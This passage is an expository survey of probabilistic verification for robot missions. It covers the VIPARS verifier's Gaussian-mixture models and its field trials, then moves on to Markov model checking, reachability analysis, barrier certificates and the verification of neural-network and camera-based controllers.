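A single Gaussian describes the robot's position well on an open floor but badly near an obstacle. Lyons and colleagues modelled a robot that drives past the corner of a wall without using its sensors. In some runs it clears the corner and reaches the goal, and in others it catches on the wall. If half the runs end at the wall, 4 metres from the start, and half at the goal, 10 metres from the start, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 7 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. It peaks at 7 metres, where the robot never stops, and gives only an 8 per cent chance of finishing within half a metre of the goal, when the real figure is about 50 per cent.

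In their other 2013 paper, Lyons and colleagues handled this with a *mixture of Gaussians*, a set of bell curves with weights that add up to 1. When a distribution meets a wall, the verifier works out what fraction lies on each side and makes a separate Gaussian for each side. An if-statement in the program splits the distribution in the same way.

Suppose a robot's sideways position follows a Gaussian centred on its planned path, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the edge of a wall is 20 centimetres to the right of the path. The robot passes the edge with probability 0.84 and hits the wall with probability 0.16, and these become the weights. The wall cuts off the right-hand side of the distribution for the robot that passes, so VIPARS replaces what remains with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, here centred 6 centimetres to the left of the path with a standard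 deviation of 16 centimetres. This approximation puts a little probability back inside the wall.

For a robot driving through a doorway, the same procedure produces a main group of positions in the passage and two small groups beside the door frame, where the robot has missed the opening. A designer can use these groups to see how often and where the robot fails.

### Obstacles that may not be there

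These early models assumed that the designer knew where the walls were. In 2017, Lyons and colleagues considered two robots that take turns advancing across a room where one to three obstacles may stand at any of several marked spots. They represented the obstacles, too, as mixtures of Gaussians, using eight small Gaussians for a rough rectangle or sixteen for a better one.

VIPARS uses the *Bhattacharyya coefficient* to measure how far the robot's possible positions coincide with an obstacle. The coefficient is 1 for two identical distributions and close to 0 for two that hardly overlap. For two equally wide Gaussians, it is 0.61 if their centres are two standard deviations apart and 0.04 if they are five apart. It measures how alike two distributions are, which is not the same as the probability of a collision. If the robot's position is accurate to 5 centimetres and the obstacle's to 50,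 and both distributions have the same centre, the coefficient is only 0.2, because one distribution is much narrower than the other. The weights VIPARS derives from the coefficient are therefore rough.

Obstacles also created a difficulty because the robot's reactions depend on its position. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be 1 metre or 3 metres from a wall, and its *avoid* behaviour starts at 2 metres. At 1 metre it senses the wall and gets a push, and at 3 metres it does not. The verifier therefore has a mixture of two positions and a mixture of two pushes, one of them zero. Ordinary convolution combines every position with every push, which gives four cases of equal weight. Two of these, with half the predicted probability, are impossible: a robot 3 metres away that swerves from a wall it can't sense, and a robot 1 metre away that doesn't react to the wall.

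Lyons and colleagues solved this by giving each Gaussian in the position mixture a label, called a colour. Each sensor reading takes the colour of the position it arises from, and the verifier combines only items of the same colour. In the example, this leaves only the two possible cases. *Probabilistic Verification of Multi-Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea as a way to represent robots with different histories of sensor readings.

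Colours remove impossible cases, but the number of possible ones still grows. If every Gaussian splits in two at each step, one becomes about a million after twenty steps. VIPARS therefore keeps only the Gaussians with the largest weights, up to ten in the 2017 missions, and rescales their weights to add up to 1.

This pruning can make a mission look safer than it is, because unusual failures tend to have small weights. Suppose a mission's true success probability is 0.79, and the discarded Gaussians have a combined weight of 0.03 and all represent collisions. After rescaling, the predicted probability is 0.79/0.97 = 0.81, so the mission passes a threshold of 0.8 that it should fail. Lyons and colleagues list pruning among the possible reasons for the differences between their predictions and their trials. In 2013 they had suggested merging small Gaussians that lie close together instead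 of deleting them, which would keep their weight in the total.

### Running the robot's own localisation code

Many robots estimate their position with *localisation* software, which compares laser readings with a map, instead of relying on counting wheel turns. Such software already exists in public code libraries, and rewriting it in PARS would take a lot of work. In *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to include the existing code in the verification.

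Localisation software and VIPARS both use probability distributions for the robot's position, but the distributions mean different things. The software's distribution represents uncertainty about the one place where the robot actually is during a mission, and the software is designed to narrow it to the correct position. The VIPARS distribution covers all the places where the robot could be at that moment in any run of the mission, so VIPARS has to keep every position and work out what would happen from each.

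The team tried two approaches. The simpler one leaves out the software and models only its effect:

estimated position = (1 − k) × true position + k × position from wheel count

At the start k is 1, so the robot relies entirely on its wheel count. At each step the verifier multiplies k by 0.99, a value the team chose after running the real software on short missions. After 100 steps k is 0.37, so if the wheel count is wrong by a metre, the estimate is wrong by 37 centimetres. After 300 steps the error is 5 centimetres. The model only allows the influence of the wheel count to shrink, and it can't represent a robot that mistakes one corridor for another or suddenly recognises a landmark.

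The other approach runs the real code, in this case a widely used program called AMCL (adaptive Monte Carlo localisation). AMCL processes one mission at a time, while VIPARS analyses all possible missions together, so Lyons and colleagues define four "wrappers" that let ordinary code act on a distribution. The simplest runs the code on the centre of each Gaussian, moves the Gaussian to the result and leaves its spread unchanged. A second also takes a new spread from the code, if the code supplies one. The other two also run the code on a set of sample positions and calculate the spread from the results.

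All four wrappers find the new centre by running the code on the old centre, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose the code calculates the robot's distance from a doorway, and the robot's position is centred on the doorway with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The code returns zero for the centre, but the average distance is 0.8 metres. The wrappers also cannot turn one Gaussian into two, so they could not show that the software might settle on either of two identical rooms.

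For AMCL, the team simplified further and used a single Gaussian with a fixed spread. VIPARS sent the Gaussian's centre to a simulator, which moved a virtual robot to that position and turned it around to collect laser readings. AMCL then returned its estimate. The simplification was necessary because AMCL's output depends on the readings it has already gathered, so two robots at the same spot may get different estimates if they took different routes. A complete version would have to replay the whole route for every sample and reset AMCL each time. Storing these histories would make that faster but would require modifying AMCL, and the aim was to use the code unchanged.

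The method can help a designer decide whether a robot needs localisation. Lyons and colleagues ran one of their waypoint missions through VIPARS with wheel counting only, and the verifier predicted that the mission would always fail because of collisions. When they moved the last waypoints by 15 centimetres, it predicted success. They did not test the wheel-counting version on a robot. If the prediction is right, a small change of route could remove the need for complex localisation software.

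### Which missions the method can handle

Lyons and colleagues report that many VIPARS verifications took less than a few minutes. VIPARS is fast partly because it represents distributions with a few parameters. Its speed also depends on the structure of behaviour-based programs, which respond repeatedly to the same set of sensor conditions and so tend to have a system period. PARS could in principle represent any program, but while Lyons and colleagues expect other behaviour-based systems to fit fairly easily, they acknowledge that general-purpose programs may not. Each MissionLab behaviour also needs a PARS version, and they wrote these only for the behaviours their own missions used.

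Most missions have several stages, such as driving to successive waypoints. VIPARS gives each stage its own system period and analyses the stages in order. The designer can start each stage with the position errors from the previous one or start it afresh. Starting afresh makes it easier to see which stage is weak, but leaves out accumulated error. If the robot in the 10-metre example drives another 10 metres, its chance of ending within tolerance is again 0.89 with a fresh start, but 0.74 if the error from the first leg carries over.

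With more than one robot, the stages can also finish in different orders. Two robots with five stages each can finish them in 252 possible orders. VIPARS follows only the most likely order, so it can miss a failure that happens when the slower robot unexpectedly gets ahead.

VIPARS also handles time poorly, because it measures time by counting repetitions and does not treat it as an uncertain quantity. In the 10-metre mission, the wheel count goes up by exactly 1 metre per second, so the model predicts that every run will last exactly ten seconds. A real robot's times would vary slightly from run to run. Lyons and colleagues found that VIPARS predicted positions much better than times, and they proposed making time a random variable like the others.

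In practice, building the library of models takes the most effort. An expert has to build each model of a robot, a sensor or a type of environment in PARS and fit it to measurements. Lyons and colleagues proposed a standard library for designers to choose from, but developed only the models they needed for their own experiments. A designer who wants to use a different robot or floor needs new measurements.

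In the basement, nobody can take those measurements. The operators may not know whether the floor is dry, with errors of 0.1 metres per second, or wet, with errors of 0.2. For the 10-metre drive, the dry model gives a predicted chance of success of 0.89 and the wet model gives 0.57. If the operators consider the two equally likely, they can include both in the calculation, which gives 0.73, below the threshold of 0.8. But the equal odds are also an assumption, and the prediction reaches 0.8 only if the probability that the floor is dry is at least 0.73.

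## How the model's predictions compared with real robots

The predictions from VIPARS are only as good as its models of the robot and the floor, so Lyons and Arkin's team also ran the missions on real robots and counted the successes. They reported these figures:

| Mission | Runs | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through five waypoints | 40 | 72% | 70% |
| Find a container within 60 seconds | 106 | 85% | 83% |
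| Two robots advance in turns, at the limit where the prediction reaches 100% | 100 | 100% | 99% |
| Drive with localisation software, 415-second limit | 50 | 18% | 76% |

The team had first measured a Pioneer robot's motion and sensing errors on an indoor floor and used them to set the model's parameters. The comparisons therefore apply to a robot and a type of floor that someone has already measured, whereas no one has measured the basement.

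### The waypoint and search missions

In the waypoint mission, the robot followed the basement scenario's route from the ramp to the target room, along a hallway about 40 metres long and around a corner. It navigated by counting wheel turns and used a gyroscope to correct its heading, with obstacle avoidance turned off. The robot reached the room in 28 of 40 runs.

VIPARS analysed the five legs of the route separately. For each leg, the team raised the required probability until the robot could no longer meet it within the time limit. The highest values it could meet were 0.91, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99. Their product is 0.715, which the team rounded up to 0.72. The full mission therefore falls below a threshold of 0.8, even though each leg passes it.

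Multiplying the five values assumes that failures on different legs are independent. This is doubtful, because a robot that is well off position at one waypoint may be more likely to miss the next. But the assumption makes little difference here, because the five values limit the mission's probability of success to between 0.69 and 0.81 however the failures are related.

The search mission took place in a mostly empty room of about 10 by 12 metres, with a tiled floor and good lighting. The robot started at the entrance and wandered until its camera, with a field of view of about 40 degrees, detected a red container. A laser scanner kept it away from the walls. The team moved the container between runs so that its positions covered the room evenly. The robot found it within 60 seconds in 88 of 106 runs. This time the model included the walls, the camera and the laser.

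The measured 83 per cent is an average over all possible container positions. A robot could reach that average by nearly always finding a container in the middle of the room and usually missing one in a far corner. VIPARS also averaged over the room, so the comparison is fair, but operators who suspect the container is in a particular corner would need the figure for that corner.

### How much the statistical tests show

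The team checked both predictions with a standard significance test. If the robot's true success rate on the waypoint mission were the predicted 72 per cent, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing as badly as the observed 28 successes in 40 runs. This is far above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, so the team did not reject the prediction, and they described the result as emphatic. The corresponding figure for the search mission was 28 per cent, and they concluded that the prediction was valid.

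Passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy because the test is based on the assumption that the prediction is right. With 40 runs, the prediction fails only if the robot succeeds 24 times or fewer. If the robot's true success rate were 60 per cent, 12 points below the prediction, the prediction would still have about a 44 per cent chance of passing. Reducing that chance to 20 per cent would take about 92 runs.

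The search experiment was a more demanding test because it had more runs, but it still had too few to settle whether the robot meets a threshold of 80 per cent. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80 per cent would still be mistaken for one with a rate of 85 per cent about half the time. By a rough calculation, the waypoint results are compatible with true success rates from about 55 to 82 per cent, and the search results with rates from about 75 to 89 per cent.

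The test also detects only predictions that are too high, because its alternative hypothesis is that the robot does worse than predicted. If the robot had succeeded in all 40 waypoint runs, the prediction of 72 per cent would have passed easily. A one-sided test may be acceptable for a guarantee, where the danger is overconfidence, but it can't show that the predictions are accurate.

Both predictions came within about two points of the measured rate, but some of that closeness must be luck. Even if the true rate were exactly 72 per cent, a 40-run experiment would give a result within two points of it only about a quarter of the time. To measure the rate to within five points either way, the team would have needed about 310 runs. The results do rule out gross errors, such as a prediction of 95 per cent for the waypoint mission. Avoiding such errors is a real achievement for a method that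 works from equations and a handful of calibration measurements.

### A corner that was not in the model

Most of the failures in the waypoint mission happened when the robot got stuck at the corner near the third waypoint. VIPARS had also given that waypoint the lowest probability. This match supports the method in a way the overall success rate does not, and the team pointed out that a designer could use the prediction to improve that leg of the route. But the model for this mission contained no walls, so no simulated robot could have got stuck on one.

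Sideways drift probably explains the failures both in the model and in the building. The third leg is the long hallway, where small heading errors can build up over about 40 metres. VIPARS predicted that the robot's sideways position at the end would have a standard deviation of about 22 centimetres. A robot that drifts too far misses the waypoint in the model and catches on the corner in the building. The drift has the same cause in both cases, but how much of it counts as a failure depends on the chosen tolerance in the model and on the position of the wall in the building.

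Suppose the corner stops any robot that drifts more than 19 centimetres to one side. With a standard deviation of 22 centimetres, 81 per cent of robots get past, which matches the prediction. If the wall were 10 centimetres nearer the path, only 66 per cent would get past, and the success rate for the whole mission would fall to about 59 per cent. The prediction would still be 72 per cent because the model does not include the wall. The 40-run test would fail to detect the error in more than a third of experiments.

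The waypoint result is therefore good evidence for the model of wheel slip, but it does little to show that VIPARS can predict collisions. Counting the failures at each waypoint would have been a better test than counting only the total. The five probabilities imply that about 60 per cent of the failures should happen at the third waypoint and about 30 per cent at the first.

### Two robots among uncertain obstacles

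In 2017 the team tested the mission in which two robots take turns advancing among obstacles that may or may not be there. After each advance, the robot that had moved messaged the other that the way was clear. The obstacles were bins with a radius of about 25 centimetres, and the team varied their number and positions over 100 runs in a laboratory. A run succeeded if both robots finished within a set distance of their goals before a time limit. The model assumed that every message arrived instantly and without errors.

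Lyons and colleagues compared whole curves showing how the probability of success rises as the limits become more generous. VIPARS predicted certain failure if both robots had to finish within 0.5 metres of their goals, and certain success if 2 metres was close enough. The researchers called the range between these distances the "Uncertain" region. The predictions were wrong by only about 0.01 outside this region, but the discrepancies inside it were much larger, up to 40 centimetres in distance.

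One group in the team made the predictions and another ran the robots, and neither saw the other's results until both had finished. This makes the results more credible, because the modellers could not adjust their parameters to fit the runs they were trying to predict. Lyons and colleagues describe the same arrangement for the missions with localisation software.

### A small timing error and a large mistake

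In the two localisation missions, a Pioneer robot followed waypoints through a mapped area, making 50 runs of each. VIPARS's predictions of the robot's final position were close to the measurements, especially when it ran the real localisation code instead of the simplified formula. Its predictions of finishing time were less accurate. With a 415-second limit on the first mission, VIPARS predicted an 18 per cent chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76 per cent of runs.

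The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the predicted success probability of 0.18 were correct, 50 runs would produce about 9 successes, but the robot had 38. The significance test used for the earlier missions would still not have rejected the prediction, because the robot did better than predicted.

A timing error of a few seconds could cause it. If the robot's completion times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the average must be about 411.5 seconds for 76 per cent of runs to finish within 415 seconds, and about 419.6 seconds for 18 per cent to do so. The difference is about 8 seconds, or 2 per cent of the mission time.

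The 8-second error noticeably affects the probability only when the limit is close to the time the robot usually takes. At 450 seconds, both averages give a probability of practically 1, and at 380 seconds both give practically 0. The error also has a larger effect when the robot's times vary less. If the standard deviation were 20 seconds instead of 5, the two probabilities would be much closer, at 0.57 and 0.41.

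Lyons and colleagues attribute the error, which makes the robot look slower than it is, to VIPARS's crude treatment of time. Operators who trusted the predicted 0.18 would have held back a robot that succeeds three times out of four. With a virus in a basement, that could be a worse mistake than sending a robot that fails. There is also no obvious reason why the error should always be in this direction.

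### Relying only on predictions near 0 or 1

From these results, Lyons and colleagues concluded that designers should avoid limits in the Uncertain region. If the prediction for a mission falls there, the designer should change the robot, its sensors or its speed until the prediction is close to 1, or call off the mission.

This advice is sensible when the limits are flexible. If a warehouse robot may take 450 seconds instead of 415, an 8-second timing error no longer matters. But a designer can't always choose the limits. An attacker may set the deadline, for example. And for the two robots in the laboratory, a requirement to finish within 1 metre of their goals was already in the Uncertain region.

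The team's earlier work also used probabilities well inside the range that they later told designers to avoid. They presented their predictions of 72 and 85 per cent as evidence of accuracy, and most of their examples required a probability of 0.8. If only predictions near 0 or 1 are reliable, an operator can use VIPARS to identify missions that are very likely to succeed or fail, but not to distinguish a 75 per cent chance of success from an 85 per cent chance.

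For the two-robot mission, the team set the region's boundaries from the predicted curve alone. They had to, if operators are to use the region before a mission, but an error in the prediction therefore moves the boundaries too. Suppose VIPARS predicted times 8 seconds too short, instead of 8 seconds too long, for the robot whose real average is 411.5 seconds. The predicted probability would then reach 0.999 at a limit of about 419 seconds, where the real probability is only 0.93. An operator following the advice would consider the mission almost certain to succeed when it would fail about one time in fourteen.

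In their other 2017 paper, Lyons and colleagues define the Uncertain region partly by the size of the prediction error. This guarantees that the predictions look good outside the region, and nobody can know the error until the robot has run. A safer rule would keep the boundaries from the predicted curve but add a margin at least as large as the timing and position errors found in earlier trials.

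Good agreement is also easy to achieve when the probability of success is near 0 or 1. Almost any model that gets the average time roughly right will predict failure with a limit of 200 seconds and success with a limit of 800. Prediction is harder when the limit is close to the robot's usual time, and the localisation mission suggests that VIPARS is reliable only when the two differ by at least several seconds.

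### Missions with a human pilot

All these robots drove themselves. The formula for mission effectiveness represented a human operator only as a single reliability figure, such as 0.97. That is too crude when a person controls one of the machines throughout the mission, because their small errors affect everything that follows.

Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Performance Guarantees for an Approach to Human in the Loop*, studied two missions in which a person flew a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, to locate a target. A ground robot then drove itself to the target. The pilot watched the quadrotor directly in one mission and flew it using video from its camera in the other.

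The team modelled the behaviour of the pilot and quadrotor as a single unit, without trying to model how the pilot thinks. They represented the pilot's skill with a linear Gaussian model, in which the result is a linear function of the input plus a normally distributed error. They set the model's parameters from calibration experiments, and different parameters represent different levels of skill. VIPARS already handles wheel slip in much the same way, so this approach suits it well.

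The pilot's skill could affect the ground robot's chance of success. Suppose, for example, that the robot must stop within 1 metre of the target and drives exactly to the location it receives. If a skilled pilot's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the robot succeeds 86 per cent of the time. If a novice's errors are twice as large, it succeeds only 39 per cent of the time, although its program and hardware are the same.

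Lyons and colleagues compared predicted with measured performance for both missions and concluded that the approach was effective. Its practical advantage is that an analyst can measure how accurately a pilot flies without a theory of human attention. But the measurements apply only to a particular combination of pilot and aircraft, so a new quadrotor, a delayed video signal or a tired pilot could require new ones. A bell curve also describes some human mistakes poorly. A pilot who picks out the wrong red container may report a location 10 metres away, an error that would be practically impossible under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

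Other researchers have modelled operators for different purposes. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) aimed to predict how changes to the team or the design would affect performance when one person supervises several vehicles. The number of vehicles matters because the operator has to divide attention between them, which a model of one pilot with one aircraft doesn't need to represent. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) designs the machine to allow for the human's imperfections. Its example is a partly autonomous aircraft that watches a road network under a remote operator's control. VIPARS, by contrast, takes the mission program as given and predicts how well it will perform with a particular pilot.

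### Whether other groups have used the method

No known study by a group outside Georgia Tech and Fordham reproduces these experiments or uses VIPARS for the group's own robots. An organisation could have used it without publishing the results, but all the published evidence for its accuracy comes from the people who developed it. That evidence includes earlier reports by Arkin and colleagues, who tested a waypoint mission, and O'Brien and colleagues, who tested a biohazard search.

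Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) cite one of the team's 2013 papers in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. For their own problem, a robot that hands objects to a person, they used PRISM, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, together with simulations and experiments. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) also aims to predict a mission's outcome before launch, for an unmanned underwater vehicle. Its method estimates the model's probabilities from expert knowledge, laboratory simulations and previous missions, then updates them as the vehicle operates. The evaluation used simulated data from 49 earlier missions to make predictions for a fiftieth, so it does not show how the method would perform on a real vehicle.

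The effort of building and calibrating new models may be one reason VIPARS did not spread. An independent test would be worth that effort if the testers used a robot and a floor that the original team had never measured, and fixed their predictions before the first run.

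## Covering every modelled case: model checking and reachable sets

VIPARS saves time by dropping the least likely positions and following only the most likely order of events, so it can miss a rare failure. Probabilistic model checking and reachability analysis cover every case in their models. Model checking works through a finite list of states, while reachability analysis follows whole sets of positions and speeds.

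### Three doors

Suppose the basement robot has to pass through three doors in a row. On each attempt it gets through with probability 0.95, backs off to try again with probability 0.03, and gets stuck permanently with probability 0.02. These numbers define a *Markov chain*, a list of states with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the current state. The states are "at door 1", "at door 2", "at door 3", "through" and "stuck". In a full model of the closed loop, each state would combine the program's variables with the robot's position and the condition of its surroundings.

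The analyst puts a question to the model in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For the model checker PRISM, the question here is P=? [F through], where F means "eventually". The tool gives each state an unknown, the probability of eventually getting through from there, and writes one equation per state:

x₁ = 0.95x₂ + 0.03x₁

x₂ = 0.95x₃ + 0.03x₂

x₃ = 0.95 + 0.03x₃

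The last equation gives x₃ = 0.95/0.97 ≈ 0.98. Substituting back gives x₁ = (0.95/0.97)³ ≈ 0.94, which is the probability that the mission succeeds. This probability accounts for every possible sequence of retries, even one in which the robot backs off fifty times. PRISM and Storm, another widely used tool, can solve such equations for models with millions of states.

If each attempt takes 15 seconds, a 60-second deadline allows four attempts. The tool then adds up the probabilities step by step instead of solving for the probability that the robot eventually gets through. The robot gets through in exactly three attempts with probability 0.857, and in at most four with probability 0.935.

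The probability of each next state in the chain depends only on the current state. If a door that has jammed once is more likely to jam again, the model needs separate states for first and later attempts, which adds to the growth in states described earlier.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability of an event. For example, a guard might send the robot through a side door, where it gets stuck with probability 0.07 instead of 0.02. A *Markov decision process* can include such alternatives without assigning them probabilities, and the model checker finds the worst one. If the side door replaces door 2, the chance of success falls from 0.94 to 0.89, so the operators can rely on a chance of at least 0.89 whatever the guard does.

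### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 0.02 chance of sticking has to be estimated, usually from trials on similar doors. Suppose the operators know only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.04, and that the chance of a retry is still 0.03. The chance of passing a door is then between 0.93 and 0.96, and the chance of mission success is between (0.93/0.97)³ ≈ 0.88 and (0.96/0.97)³ ≈ 0.97. The mission is certain to meet a threshold of 0.8 but may miss one of 0.9.

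This is an *interval Markov model*, the simplest kind of *robust* Markov model. Robust models allow a set of values for each probability, and the model checker computes the worst and best results those values permit. For the 10-metre drive on a floor that may be dry or wet, the range is 0.57 to 0.89, whereas averaging with equal odds gave 0.73. The range is safer unless the operators have good reason to believe the odds, in which case the average is more useful.

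Analysts usually calculate the intervals from counts. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson formula, whose stated confidence holds for any number of trials but which gives wider intervals. If a door stuck twice in 100 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of sticking is about 0.002 to 0.07. Narrowing it to roughly 0.01 to 0.04 takes about 400 attempts. A model with many intervals needs higher confidence in each one, because a single wrong interval can invalidate the result. With three doors measured separately at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all three intervals are right could be as low as 85 per cent.

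### Following every position at once

Listing states works better for doors than for open floors, where a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Reachability analysis starts with a set that contains every possible starting state. It then calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, repeats this up to the time limit, and checks that no set touches the unsafe region.

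Suppose a robot starts somewhere in the first 0.1 metres of a corridor and moves at 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. After one second it is between 0.4 and 0.7 metres along, and after five seconds between 2.0 and 3.1. It cannot hit a wall at 3.5 metres in that time, however its speed varies within those limits. This result involves no probabilities, but it holds only if the assumed limits are correct. If a ramp lets the robot reach 0.8 metres per second, the upper bound after five seconds rises to 4.1 metres, which is past the wall.

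With several variables, the true reachable set can have a complicated shape. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing it exactly is generally intractable when the motion is nonlinear or the controller is a neural network. Tools therefore compute a larger, simpler set, such as a box, that certainly contains the true one. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, the robot is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may be unable to reach any of the overlap.

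This surplus can grow quickly. For example, a robot might turn on the spot, 45 degrees at a time, beside a pillar whose centre is 60 centimetres away. The robot's estimate of the pillar's position is a square 10 centimetres wide. Relative to the robot, that square turns by 45 degrees at the first step, and the analysis encloses it in the smallest upright box that fits, which is 14 centimetres wide. The next step turns this box, and the analysis encloses it in a larger one. After a full circle the box is 160 centimetres wide and covers the robot, so the analysis warns of a collision although neither the robot nor the pillar has changed position.

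Analysts can reduce false alarms by using shapes that turn with the motion, or by splitting the starting set into small cells and analysing each separately. Splitting works well with few variables. Cutting two variables into 128 slices each makes 16,384 cells, but doing the same with twelve makes about 2 × 10²⁵. Working backwards from the unsafe region can also help. Analysts calculate which states could lead to a collision and check that the robot starts in none of them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead works backwards from the goal to find states from which the system is certain to reach it, and combines this with forward analysis.

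### A line the robot cannot cross

*Barrier certificates* prove safety without computing the reachable set at all. Take a robot that drives towards a wall and can slow down by a = 1 metre per second every second. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed, and define

B = v²/(2a) + 0.1 − d

The first term is the robot's stopping distance, so B is negative as long as the robot could stop with more than 10 centimetres to spare. Suppose the program brakes fully as soon as B reaches zero. At 1 metre per second, this happens 0.6 metres from the wall. While the robot brakes, its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as its distance to the wall, so B stays at zero and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

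A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never changes from zero or negative to positive as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system stays safe for as long as it runs from any of those starting states. When disturbances are random, a similar function limits the probability of becoming unsafe. If the function is never negative, is at least 1 throughout the unsafe region, and does not increase on average, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most the function's starting value. For example, a starting value of 0.05 means a chance of at most 5 per cent.

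The hard part is finding the function. Analysts may search among polynomials or train a neural network as the certificate, but they must still prove that it has the required properties. A failed search doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. The certificate is also only as reliable as the model of the motion. If a wet floor halves the braking in the example, the robot needs a metre to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second. A barrier certificate proves only a safety property, not that the robot will ever reach its goal.

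### Controllers that are neural networks

Many robots now act on a *policy*, a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early attempts to analyse such robots with existing tools. One method rewrote a network's smooth S-shaped units as differential equations so tools for hybrid automata could analyse the network and the robot together.

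Newer methods often work with units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output follows a bent line. A verifier can bound this line with two straight ones, such as 0 below and (x + 1)/2 above. These bounds are easy to combine through many layers, but they are loose. When x is 0, the output is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to 0.5. Splitting the unit into a positive case and a negative case removes this error, but 50 such units have about 10¹⁵ combinations of cases. Verifiers therefore split units only where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property being checked holds.

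In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply this idea to the network and the robot's motion together, over many time steps. They tested their tool on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, each of which requires the system to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both. The requirement holds in eight of the problems, and the tool proved it in six of those. For the four problems where the requirement does not hold, the tool computed reachable sets. The largest systems it certified had six variables, and those proofs took a few seconds or less. None of the six tools in the comparison could certify a quadrotor with 12 variables over 50 steps.

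No tool could solve a spacecraft-docking problem with just four variables either, so size is not the only obstacle. The comparison also used fixed time steps instead of continuous motion, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps. Every controller in it received numbers such as speed and heading directly, whereas a robot in a basement would have to work them out from camera or laser data.

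### Taxiing by camera

An analyst can easily specify that an aircraft is within 10 metres of a runway's centre line, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway, so the analyst doesn't know which inputs to check when the system uses a camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by replacing the camera with a second neural network.

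Katz and colleagues studied a system that steers a Cessna down a runway at 5 metres per second using a camera on the wing. Even when shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels, each image contains 128 numbers. They took 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway from a flight simulator and used them to train a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generator turns four numbers into an image. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the other two represent variation such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Feeding the generator's images into the controller gave a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.

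The team divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands possible in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a heading reasonably close to straight. If the heading is within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The inconclusive cells on the runway were near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and from these it probably does leave the runway.

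These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, which is a sensible check but cannot show what happens in rain or on another runway. They also found that extreme values of the two extra numbers gave images with odd flaws, so they cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8. This hardly worsened the match with the training images but excluded about a third of the possible combinations.

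*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of the camera to calculate the image of a runway as seen from a landing aircraft. The calculation is exact where it applies, but few scenes are as simple as a runway's outline.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network together with a table of errors. They studied an experimental Boeing system whose network, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 images with known answers and counted its mistakes. For heading, they found:

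| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and a similar table for position, become the probabilities in a Markov chain that PRISM can check. The chain's size does not depend on the network's size. The researchers asked how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or to turn more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

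The first two moves can be worked out by hand, and they show how to calculate a probability of failure from an ordinary accuracy table. An aircraft that is centred and straight continues straight with probability 0.61, turns left needlessly with probability 0.12 and turns right needlessly with probability 0.27. After a needless right turn, it turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of breaking the limit within two moves is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 per cent. This is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings and a single command moves the aircraft from one to the next.

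Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to err, after which the system takes another picture. The check rejected 18 per cent of the images and reduced the chance of breaking the heading limit within two moves to about 0.4 per cent.

Both figures assume that errors on successive images are independent. If a right-hand heading has a 0.107 chance of being mistaken for a left-hand one, the probability of two such mistakes in a row is then 0.011. But if a skid mark causes the first mistake, it is probably still in view in the next image, and the probability of two in a row is close to 0.107. The same objection applies to the check, since a second image taken a moment later may be no better than the first.

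Both systems only follow a line, so neither finds its way around an airport. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still describes autonomous taxiing as an unsolved challenge.

### How far to trust a table of errors

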